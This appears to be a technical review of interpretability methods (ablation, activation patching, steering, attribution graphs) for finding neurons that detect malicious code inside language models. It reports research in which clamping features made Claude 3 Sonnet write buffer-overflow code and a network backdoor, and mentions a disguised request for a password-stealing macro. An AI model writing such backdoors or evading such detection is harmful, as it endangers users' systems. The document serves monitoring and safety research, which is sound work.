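One method of describing a neuron starts with the passages that activate it most strongly. A language model reads 10 to 20 of them and writes a description, and repeats this until there are 25 candidates. A second model, the simulator, is given only a candidate description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token in held-out passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. The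 method keeps the candidate with the highest score.

Scoring can expose a description that merely sounds plausible. For one neuron, a description about stability, reliability and quality scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, because the neuron was mostly responding to letters. A supposed malware neuron could similarly be responding to "mal", including in "malformed".

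The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for human ones, and cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model. That is cheap enough to make them a practical way to find candidates. However, a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in activation, even on passages that favour the description. When the method chooses between candidates, it uses 25 held-out passages: the 20 that activate the neuron most and five random ones. This selection leaves out near misses such as backup scripts, as did the detection test that Tigges and colleagues ran.

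Choi and colleagues drew their passages from chat logs and web pages. They limited each passage to 95 tokens, including a standard 30-token opening, and few credential-stealing scripts would fit in that length. They also found that some behaviour depends on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

*NeuronScope* (2026) separates the meanings of neurons that have several, and repeatedly revises its explanation after checking it against the neuron's activations. In three open models, this produced higher correlations than methods that write a description only once. Its explanations should be better starting points, but an investigator would still have to test them on the hard sets.

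### Neurons chosen without labels

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons chosen this way as detectors in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using each neuron's top passages, its automated description and the words that the J-lens associates with its output. The neurons needed no training or labelled examples.

These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search and generally better than similarity search, which looks for text close in meaning to a query. Trained classifiers usually did better than the neurons. The neurons' advantage over both search methods suggests that they respond to more than a list of alarming words.

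The size of that disadvantage probably depends on the dataset, since the performance of trained classifiers also varies widely. The classifier in *Safety Beyond the Interface* had an F1 of 0.991 on WildJailbreak but only 0.827 on BeaverTails and 0.835 on AEGIS, two other safety datasets. It has 12.6 million parameters, yet its BeaverTails score is close to the 0.844 of WildGuard, a separate moderation model with 7 billion. An investigator with labelled samples can therefore train a strong alternative to any neuron with little compute.

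Detecting harmful text is also a different task from detecting malicious code. Shone and Dunlap use cybersecurity material elsewhere in their work, but to study whether training can remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Their detection result is a reason to try neurons on code, especially for a new kind of attack with few known samples, but an auditor can't use it to predict recall or the false-positive rate.

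Choosing a neuron without labels leaves all the labelled samples available for testing, apart from those needed to set a threshold. This holds only if the investigator commits to a neuron before testing. Trying fifty well-described neurons on the labelled samples and reporting the best would mean using those samples to choose the neuron.

### Asking the model instead

The simplest alternative is to show a language model the code and ask whether it is malicious. Ryan and colleagues did this with 13 models, five prompting strategies and several settings for the randomness of the output. GPT-4.1 had the highest average F1, 0.99, followed by Llama 3.3 70B with 0.77. The average across all 13 models was 0.57.

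The prompt made a large difference. A plain request averaged 0.65, and asking the models to explore several lines of reasoning raised this to 0.75. Adding worked examples lowered it to 0.21. A model that called every package malicious would have scored about 0.18, so many of the poor results probably came from models that flagged almost everything. A fair comparison between a neuron and a model's answers therefore needs a good prompt, because a bad one will make the neuron look better than it is.

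GPT-4.1 scored impressively, but on a small test. Ryan and colleagues used only 103 of their 4,070 packages for the yes-or-no question, 10 malicious and 93 benign. Catching all 10 malicious packages would be consistent with a true recall as low as about 74%, and raising no false alarms on the 93 benign ones would be consistent with a false-positive rate as high as about 3%. At PyPI's estimated ratio of benign to malicious packages, a 3% rate would make roughly seven in ten alarms false. The benign packages also had at most 260 lines of code, so the result is weak evidence about performance on large ones.

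The models did much worse when asked to identify which of 47 warning signs a malicious package contained. GPT-4.1's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.44. The average F1 was 0.05 for code that runs when another program imports the package, and zero for code that steals from cryptocurrency wallets. Ryan and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the models' understanding is shallow. They may be right, but choosing among 47 labels is a much harder task, and a person could also recognise an attack without naming every technique in it.

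In a sample of 100 explanations from Llama 3.3 70B, 83 were correct, 11 were wrong and 6 were partly correct. Its mistakes included treating a standard Python setup utility as malicious, flagging harmless Base64 decoding, and marking email addresses from a provider known for privacy as suspicious. All of these belong in the hard test sets, because a neuron in the same model may respond to the same things.

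GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, and auditors can now use stronger models. A neuron in a small open model is unlikely to be more accurate than those models, but it could still be worth using if it is much cheaper to run or catches files that the other methods miss.

Comparing the neuron with the model's own answers, package by package, shows whether the neuron detects anything the model's answers miss. Suppose each catches 80 of 100 malicious packages. If they catch the same 80, the neuron adds nothing to recall. If they miss different packages, flagging a package when either one does could catch as many as all 100, but would also include the false alarms of both. Malicious packages on which the neuron fires but the model answers "harmless" deserve a closer look, because the model may contain information about the attack that doesn't affect its answer.

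## Testing whether the model uses the candidate

A neuron can detect malicious code very well without affecting the model's answer when someone asks whether the code is malicious. For example, a neuron that responds to credential theft in a script might only help the model predict the next line.

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, found a gap of this kind with vulnerable code. Wiryadi trained probes for five open models on pairs of Python functions, one from before a security fix and one from after. On new functions with the same four types of flaw as the training pairs, the probes were right 72–77% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 49–52% of the time, which is about chance. On 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, the probes gave the vulnerable function a higher score than its fixed version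 in 61–67% of cases, while the models gave both functions the same verdict in 72–97% of cases.

The probes' advantage on the new types was modest, and it shrank further when Wiryadi let the models reason first and then compared their probabilities for "yes" and "no". Still, the activations contained information that the written verdicts mostly didn't reflect. To find out whether a verdict depends on a particular neuron, an investigator has to change that neuron's activation and see whether the verdict changes.

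### Choosing the new value

Ablation replaces the neuron's activation with a value meant to remove its contribution. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input, usually a random one. Amplification instead multiplies the activation, for example by 2, to see whether the output moves in the opposite direction from ablation.

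Some neurons are rarely near zero, so zero isn't always a normal "off" value. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that replacing a neuron's value with either zero or its mean can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. If the output then changes, it's hard to tell whether the neuron matters or the model is reacting to the abnormal activations. The paper's main experiments therefore substitute the neuron's value on a matched alternative input. When the researchers repeated the experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using zero and the mean, the same group of neurons mattered more under all three methods.

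Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. For a matched pair of scripts, let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the malicious and harmless versions. Replacing the activation on the malicious script with a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a_mal − a_harm)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, −1 gives it the harmless script's value, and 0 puts it halfway between. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the malicious script and 1 on the harmless one. Zero ablation is then a dose of −1.5, which goes somewhat further than swapping in the harmless value. If the activations are 5 and 4, zero ablation is a dose of −9. Two investigators could therefore both report that they "switched off" a neuron when they had applied very different doses.

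A better test uses several deliberately chosen doses, such as 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. If the verdict shifts steadily as the dose changes, the neuron probably matters over its normal range. We learn little about what the neuron does on real scripts if the verdict shifts only at −9.

### Patching between two scripts

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The investigator asks the model whether the credential-stealing script is malicious (the clean run) and asks the same question about its matched backup script (the corrupted run). The score is the logit for "malicious" minus the logit for "harmless". A logit is the number the model computes for a token before converting it into a probability.

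Suppose the score is 3 for the credential stealer and −1 for the backup script. The investigator runs the backup script again with the neuron's activation copied from the credential stealer, and the score rises to 1. The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.5

Copying this one activation moved the score halfway from the harmless script's value to the malicious script's. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which uses nearly the same formula, notes that the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative if the patch moves the score away from the malicious script's value, and above 1 if the patch moves the score past that value. If the two original scores are close together, the denominator is small and even a trivial change gives a large result. The scripts should also line up token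 by token, since a neuron has a separate activation at each token.

A yes-or-no measure can hide a real effect. If a patch lowers the score from 3 to 1 but the verdict stays "malicious", accuracy doesn't change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends continuous measures such as the logit difference for exploration, though it accepts that accuracy can suit a final confirmation. Continuous measures can also disagree with each other. In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that one token position looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. An investigator who tries several measures should report all of them.

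Patching the malicious activation into the harmless script tests whether it is sufficient to change the verdict. Patching the harmless activation into the malicious script tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If the model answers "malicious" only when one neuron responds to credential files and another to an upload, removing either activation changes the verdict, but adding just one to a harmless script does nothing. If either neuron is enough by itself, adding one changes the verdict but removing one does nothing. An investigator who runs only the removal test would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. (For a whole circuit, sufficiency means that the circuit can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model.)

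### When other components hide the effect

Removing a component sometimes changes the output less than expected because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. Earlier work had found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small that behaved similarly.

This self-repair makes a small ablation effect hard to interpret. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) discusses whether a component with a large direct effect is unimportant if others compensate perfectly when it is ablated, or important but backed up. The paper treats this as a fairly minor problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate rarely hides them. Ablation is more likely to miss a borderline candidate or a single neuron whose function several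 others share.

Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the compensating parts don't switch on after the damage at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single detail. In each model, just one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then changed those core neurons by different doses and measured the contribution E of other units further along:

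E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to them. When γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight. Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the score and a counterweight with a γ of −1 subtracts 1. Removing the core neuron's signal (a dose of 0) also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the score falls by 3, not 4. The counterweight hasn't added anything to the score, although the smaller drop makes it look as if it were compensating for the lost signal.

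Of 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The straight lines also predicted the results at held-out doses. However, the researchers had selected units whose output vectors promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. They also studied only one task.

The result shows that a verdict can depend heavily on a single neuron, which is somewhat encouraging for the malware question. But the core neuron in Llama promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so it may be closer to a neuron for giving affirmative answers than to a detector of factual accuracy. Someone who asks "Is this code malicious?" could find a neuron that fires before every "yes", separates malicious from harmless code perfectly and changes the verdict when ablated, even though it has nothing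 to do with malware. Also asking "Is this code safe?" would reveal the problem, because the neuron would then fire on the harmless scripts.

### Damage that only looks specific

If ablating a candidate stops the model from recognising malware, there are several dull explanations to exclude first.

| Control | What it helps to exclude |
|---|---|
| Ablate random neurons of similar activation size | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
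| Test unrelated tasks | The ablation damages the model in general |
| Report malicious and harmless scripts separately | The model has simply shifted towards one answer |
| Use several doses | The effect depends on abnormal activations |

Random neurons make a fair comparison only if the intervention changes them about as much as it changes the candidate. If the candidate's activation is usually 6 and the random neurons sit near 0, setting them all to zero barely changes the random ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by shifting language-specific neurons away from their usual activations, then shifting random neurons from the same layers by the same amount relative to their normal variation. In SmolLM3-3B, the language neurons' damage score on the target language was 1.395, compared with 0.010 for the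 random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random neurons did equal damage to the target language and to others, as expected from general noise.

Learned features need the same kind of test. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines 26 features associated with a model correcting itself after researchers steer it off course. As a control, the researchers also ablated three random sets of 26 features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, using the same prompts and random seeds. Self-correction fell greatly only when they ablated the chosen features.

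A neuron can pass the random control and still not be specific to malware. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small number of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, while removing the same number of random neurons does limited damage. A collapsed model would fail at arithmetic as well as at detecting malware. The risk of mistaking general damage for a malware-specific effect is greater in code models. When Yin and colleagues removed 14,304 units (about 1% of the total) that weren't specific to any one programming language, the model's success rate at writing code fell to zero in all five languages they tested.

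*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured this problem in five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than removing random components of the same kinds. But with one common method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

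Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, which supports studying neurons, but they varied between examples of the same task. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. A neuron that matters for one credential stealer may therefore be irrelevant to another, so an investigator should report the effect on each script as well as the average.

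A shift towards one answer can also look like a change in ability. If ablation makes a model label all code harmless, its recall on malware falls to zero, but its accuracy on harmless code becomes perfect. Reporting results for both classes reveals this kind of collapse, which Dao and colleagues saw in one of their experiments.

A large difference between a candidate feature and a control can still mislead. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked in Gemma-2-2b for learned features related to whether the model's Python solutions worked. When they stopped the model from writing along one feature's direction, 83.6% of its previously correct solutions broke, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated control feature. But the model now produced comments or nothing at all, so the direction seems to matter for producing any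 code, not for getting it right.

Their other results show that the gap between detecting errors and correcting them can be large. One feature predicted incorrect solutions with an F1 of 0.821, but its AUROC was only about 0.6, so it ranked solutions poorly. When they amplified a separate feature meant to improve the code, they fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of the right ones. In another experiment, with a dose about ten times larger, even the control feature ruined the output.

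### Twenty units in Gemma-2-2b

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann used ablation to study how a model judges whether code is vulnerable. They asked Gemma-2-2b which of 472 C and C++ functions were vulnerable (half were). They looked for attention heads that behaved differently on the two kinds of code, and for MLP units with a higher average activation on vulnerable code. They then disabled some of these heads and units, as well as whole layers.

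| Intervention | Vulnerable functions still judged vulnerable | Safe functions still judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20 units in layer 7 set to zero | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 set to zero | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| All of layer 10 set to its average | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| All of layer 11 set to its average | 6.0% | 64.9% |

Disabling 20 units eliminated half of the "vulnerable" verdicts. The researchers ran the ablations only on functions that the intact model had already classified correctly, so the 100% in the first row doesn't mean that the model was a perfect detector.

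The paper doesn't give the number of functions in each group, but its percentages fit 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions: 42 of 83 is 50.6%, 209 of 222 is 94.1%, and the combined 251 of 305 is 82.3%, the paper's overall accuracy. If those were all the functions that the model originally got right, out of 236 of each kind, it had caught only about 35% of the vulnerable ones. Disabling the units would then have reduced that to about 18%, plus any previously missed functions that the model now judged vulnerable, which the experiment didn't count.

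The test also included only functions that Gemma had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Even a change that flipped verdicts at random would lower it, without affecting anything specific to security. By the same calculation, 41 vulnerable functions became "safe" and only 13 safe ones became "vulnerable". This imbalance could mean that the units carry evidence of vulnerability. But disabling the attention head or layer 10 produced the same pattern, so Gemma may instead tend to answer "safe" whenever something disturbs it.

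A comparison with 20 random layer 7 units of similar activation size would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't describe using separate sets of functions to choose and test the units, or testing the ablated model on an unrelated task.

The 20 units are also probably transcoder features rather than neurons in the usual sense. The paper calls them neurons and says they make up less than 0.2% of the layer, which implies more than 10,000 units, but Gemma-2-2b has only 9,216 MLP neurons per layer. The researchers used a tool called Circuit Tracer with transcoders. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* lists a transcoder set for this model from Google's Gemma Scope project, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* labels that set "16K", which would fit the percentage. If so, the result is not direct evidence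 about any of the model's own neurons.

Function length is another possible explanation. The paper reports that vulnerable functions activated roughly 25,000 to 220,000 units per layer on average, and safe ones 5,000 to 15,000. These totals are too large to come from a single token, so they must count activations over many tokens, and a longer function will have a higher total even if its code is safe. The paper doesn't report the functions' lengths or match the two groups by length. However, vulnerable and safe functions were generally indistinguishable in layers 4 to 23 when compared by the overall size of the residual stream.

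Length could affect the findings about attention as well. The researchers scored each head by how sharply it focused on particular tokens, and the five highest-ranked heads all focused more sharply when the code was safe. They took this as evidence that the heads respond to safe patterns and that the model judges code vulnerable when those patterns are missing. But attention tends to spread out more over longer text, so the same result could appear if the vulnerable functions were longer.

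The result of ablating the layer-0 head is also evidence against this explanation. The head is fifth on the list of supposed safety detectors. If the model judged code vulnerable because such heads detected no signs of safety, disabling one should produce more "vulnerable" verdicts, but disabling this one produced far fewer.

The experiment does show that changing these units affects Gemma's verdicts. A stronger test would use functions from before and after a fix, as Wiryadi did, because the two versions are usually close in length and style. It would also include the functions the model got wrong and the random units.

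### Steering with the code features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Steering adds or increases a signal to see whether the output moves towards the concept. The best-known examples involving code come from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues found three learned features in Claude 3 Sonnet that were relevant to unsafe code. One fired on security vulnerabilities, another on a wide range of programming errors, and the third on discussions of backdoors.

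The error feature fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The vulnerability and backdoor features responded to images, even though the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. The vulnerability feature fired on pictures of people getting past security measures, and the backdoor feature fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. This generalisation is impressive, but it makes both features worse detectors of malicious code, because they also fire on images that contain no code.

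The researchers then clamped the features, holding their activations at a chosen value. When they clamped the vulnerability feature to five times its highest observed activation, Claude wrote a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a string, causing a buffer overflow, and never released the memory. Without the intervention, it wrote the program correctly. Clamping the backdoor feature made it write a backdoor that opened a network port, with a variable named "socket_backdoor". Clamping the error feature to three times its maximum made Claude produce a false error message for working code.

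These experiments show that the features' directions can cause relevant behaviour, which a list of activating examples can't show, but they don't establish that Claude used the vulnerability feature when it reviewed or wrote code normally. If a feature's activation is 0 on safe code and at most 10 on vulnerable code, clamping it to 50 is a dose of 9 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, where the highest activation on vulnerable code would be 1. A strong enough push along a direction related to bad code may produce bad code whether or not the model normally relies on that direction. To find out whether Claude relies on the feature, a researcher would have to remove it while Claude reviews vulnerable functions and check whether Claude still finds the flaws.

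The error feature came closer to such a test. When the researchers gave Claude faulty code and clamped the feature to a large negative value, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. This suggests that the feature affects how Claude handles errors, although an SAE feature's activation is never negative in normal use. Templeton and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the features are useful for safety.

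The researchers compared how active each feature was with how much it mattered when Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the largest effect on the answer. The feature for California, an essential step in the reasoning, ranked 97th by activation. Gradient attribution, which estimates each feature's effect, did much better, with eight of its top ten also in the top ten for removal. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, but it supports including gradient attribution when drawing up a shortlist.

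## Tracing a circuit through a language model

Ablating a neuron can show that it affects whether the model labels a script malicious, but not what made the neuron fire or how its output influenced the answer. Finding that out requires tracing the path from the neuron back to the code and forward to the word "malicious". Researchers have traced circuits at several levels of detail, from whole attention heads down to single weights.

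### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known early circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences.

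The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with the output it gave on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. They let this change reach only one destination, such as the final logits, without passing through other heads. They called this path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets a change spread through all later layers, so it can't separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

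Three heads pushed the model's output strongly and directly towards "Mary". They attended mostly to that name and copied it, so the researchers called them name movers. The researchers then looked for heads that influenced where the name movers attended, and found four that steered them away from "John". They continued in this way until they had identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
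|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | Detects that "John" has already appeared |
| Induction | Detects the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Pushes against the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if the name movers are disabled |

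The work was impressive, but it took a great deal of manual analysis to explain how the model handles one very regular kind of sentence. The circuit also left out the MLPs. Disabling any single MLP except the first did little harm, but the model couldn't do the task at all when the researchers disabled every MLP after the first. An MLP neuron that detected malicious code wouldn't appear in a circuit of this kind, however important it was.

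### Automating the search

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the patching. Its algorithm, ACDC, treats heads and MLPs as the nodes of a graph and the connections between them as edges. It works back from the output towards the input, replacing the information that passes along each edge with information from a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

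One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

ACDC's main drawback is computing time, because it has to run the model again for every edge it tests. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges at this level of detail. The results also depend heavily on the threshold and on how the researcher measures the change in output. ACDC tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. That would matter for malware detection, since Dao and colleagues found neurons that hinder it as well as neurons that help it.

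A faster method estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored each edge by multiplying the change in activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the output measure. The same kind of score can rank candidate neurons. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores. On two of three tasks, this recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did. But when they compared the estimates with the true effects of patching on one task, the match was weak (R² = 0.27). They recommend using gradients to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

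Another weakness of gradient scores is that they rank each edge separately. A high-scoring edge may lead to a component whose own outgoing edges are left out, and the edge then contributes nothing to the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives this as a reason for preferring ACDC. In models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from a refined gradient method recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

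*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for choosing the edges together. It gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, adjusts all the numbers by gradient descent, and finally rounds each one to "keep" or "remove". In CodeLlama-13B, the edges it kept, about 0.04% of the total (roughly 1,500), matched the full model at evaluating logical expressions. The method needs extra memory because it stores each component's output separately, and for large models the researchers had to spread the work over several graphics processors.

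All these experiments treated each MLP as a single node or left MLPs out. A circuit might therefore show that the MLP in layer 12 affects whether the model labels code as malware, but not which of its thousands of neurons is responsible.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is more detailed. It shows how individual features contributed to one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in seven steps:

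1. They replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features, which imitate the MLPs' outputs. Theirs are cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. This shortens the paths, from an average of 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders to 2.3.
2. They add error terms. With the transcoder alone, an 18-layer test model kept the same top prediction on only about half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore calculate what the transcoder gets wrong at each point and add it back as a fixed quantity, called an error node. The outputs then match the original model's exactly on that prompt.
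3. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation (the rescaling before each half of a layer) at their values from the original run. One feature's direct effect on another feature's input is then linear.
4. They compute the edges. The edge from a source s to a target t is A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activation adds to the target's input. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input.
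5. They prune the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes.
6. They group features that play the same role on the prompt. For example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but in a task about acronyms all that mattered was that the word begins with D. The researchers do this grouping by hand.
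7. They test the result by changing groups of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The Circuit Tracer library carries out the computation on open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Neuronpedia offers it through a web page that requires no programming. Users can trace the difference between two logits, so an investigator could start from the logit for "malicious" minus the logit for "harmless".

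### A toy graph for a credential stealer

Suppose a model has read a short script and is about to classify it. Feature A responds to code that reads a credentials file and has an activation of 4. Feature B responds to code that sends data to a server and has an activation of 2. Both feed feature C, and all three feed the logit for "malicious".

| Edge | Activation × effect per unit | Contribution |
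|---|---|---|
| A → C | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| B → C | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| A → "malicious" | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |
| B → "malicious" | 2 × (−0.25) | −0.5 |
| C → "malicious" | 5 × 0.6 | 3 |

C receives 2 + 3 = 5. Suppose it outputs its total input if that is above 4, and zero otherwise. Its activation is then 5, and the logit is 1 − 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. B's direct edge is negative, perhaps because most code that sends data to a server is harmless, but B still raises the logit through C.

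We can also add up the contributions by path. A contributes 1 directly and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 through C, for a total of 2.2. B contributes −0.5 directly and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 through C, for a total of 1.3. The two totals add up to 3.5, as before.

Removing A would lower C's input to 3, which is below its threshold, so C would switch off. The logit would then fall by 4, to −0.5, rather than by the 2.2 one might expect from the graph. The graph correctly divides up the logit that the model produced, but it doesn't directly give the logit the model would produce without A. This is one reason the seventh step is necessary.

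If the transcoder had no feature for sending data, B's contribution of 3 to C would come from an error node instead, and the graph would show that C fired but not why.

The matched backup script could activate A and B just as strongly and produce the same logit of 3.5. A graph can therefore have readable features and contributions that add up to the correct logit, yet describe a circuit that detects only credentials leaving the computer.

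### Two cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model released in 2024. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

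The graph showed two paths from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The other was more direct. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

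For the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppression can change an answer simply by damaging the model, but random damage is very unlikely to produce California's capital.

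The other case concerned rhyme. The model received a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features at the line break and activated one for "green", the final word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

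The rhyme case is relevant to code because a unit can affect an output many tokens later. If a model is about to write a backdoor, the most informative activations may come well before the first suspicious function call. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

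Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes and say these capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. An auditor who picks a malicious package at random should therefore expect the method to fail more often than it works, even without the added difficulty of code.

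### What the graphs miss

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model answered B, 1945. The graph showed features for the letter B promoting the answer "B", but it left out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step took place in the attention patterns.

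The same problem is likely to arise with code. A script might read a credentials file into a variable on line 5 and upload that variable on line 30. To recognise the theft, the model has to connect the two lines, probably through attention. The graph would show the information from line 5 arriving at line 30, but it wouldn't explain why an attention head attended to line 5 rather than to a harmless line.

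Error nodes can also prevent researchers from tracing a circuit. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, but disguised the request with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request, because almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. They think the transcoder did badly because the request was so unlike ordinary text. Malware authors deliberately disguise their code, so the method may work worst on the code an audit most needs to examine.

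The graphs also show only active features. Suppose a model calls a package harmless because a feature for well-known software has suppressed a feature for credential theft. The suppressed feature has an activation of zero, so it doesn't appear in the graph. An investigator can find it by comparing the package with a similar one that the model calls malicious, but must first suspect that a feature was suppressed.

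Long inputs also make tracing harder. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, so a 400-token script would have about 94,000 active features and more than four billion possible pairs. Partly for this reason, Circuit Tracer lets users limit how many features it traces, but a limit could exclude a weak feature that matters.

### Tracing neurons directly

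Arora and colleagues dispensed with transcoders and traced circuits through the MLP neurons themselves, so their graphs need no error nodes for the MLPs.

Arora and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues kept the neurons with the largest activations, while Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output. The second method is a fairer test because a very active neuron may hardly affect the answer.

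Two changes made the neuron circuits much smaller. Earlier work had often treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons, and using the activations of the hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second change was to replace integrated gradients, the usual attribution method, with a newer one called RelP.

Integrated gradients compares two sentences that call for different answers. It averages the gradient at several points between a neuron's activation on one sentence and its activation on the other. The researchers used ten points, which required ten backward passes, while RelP needs only one. RelP freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation and the switching part of each neuron's gate, so that the remaining computation is closer to linear. A gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so RelP also halves the gradient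 through each multiplication to avoid counting the same contribution twice. It then scores each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the logit difference in this simplified model. The researchers use the simplified model only to choose neurons, and test the resulting circuit on the original model.

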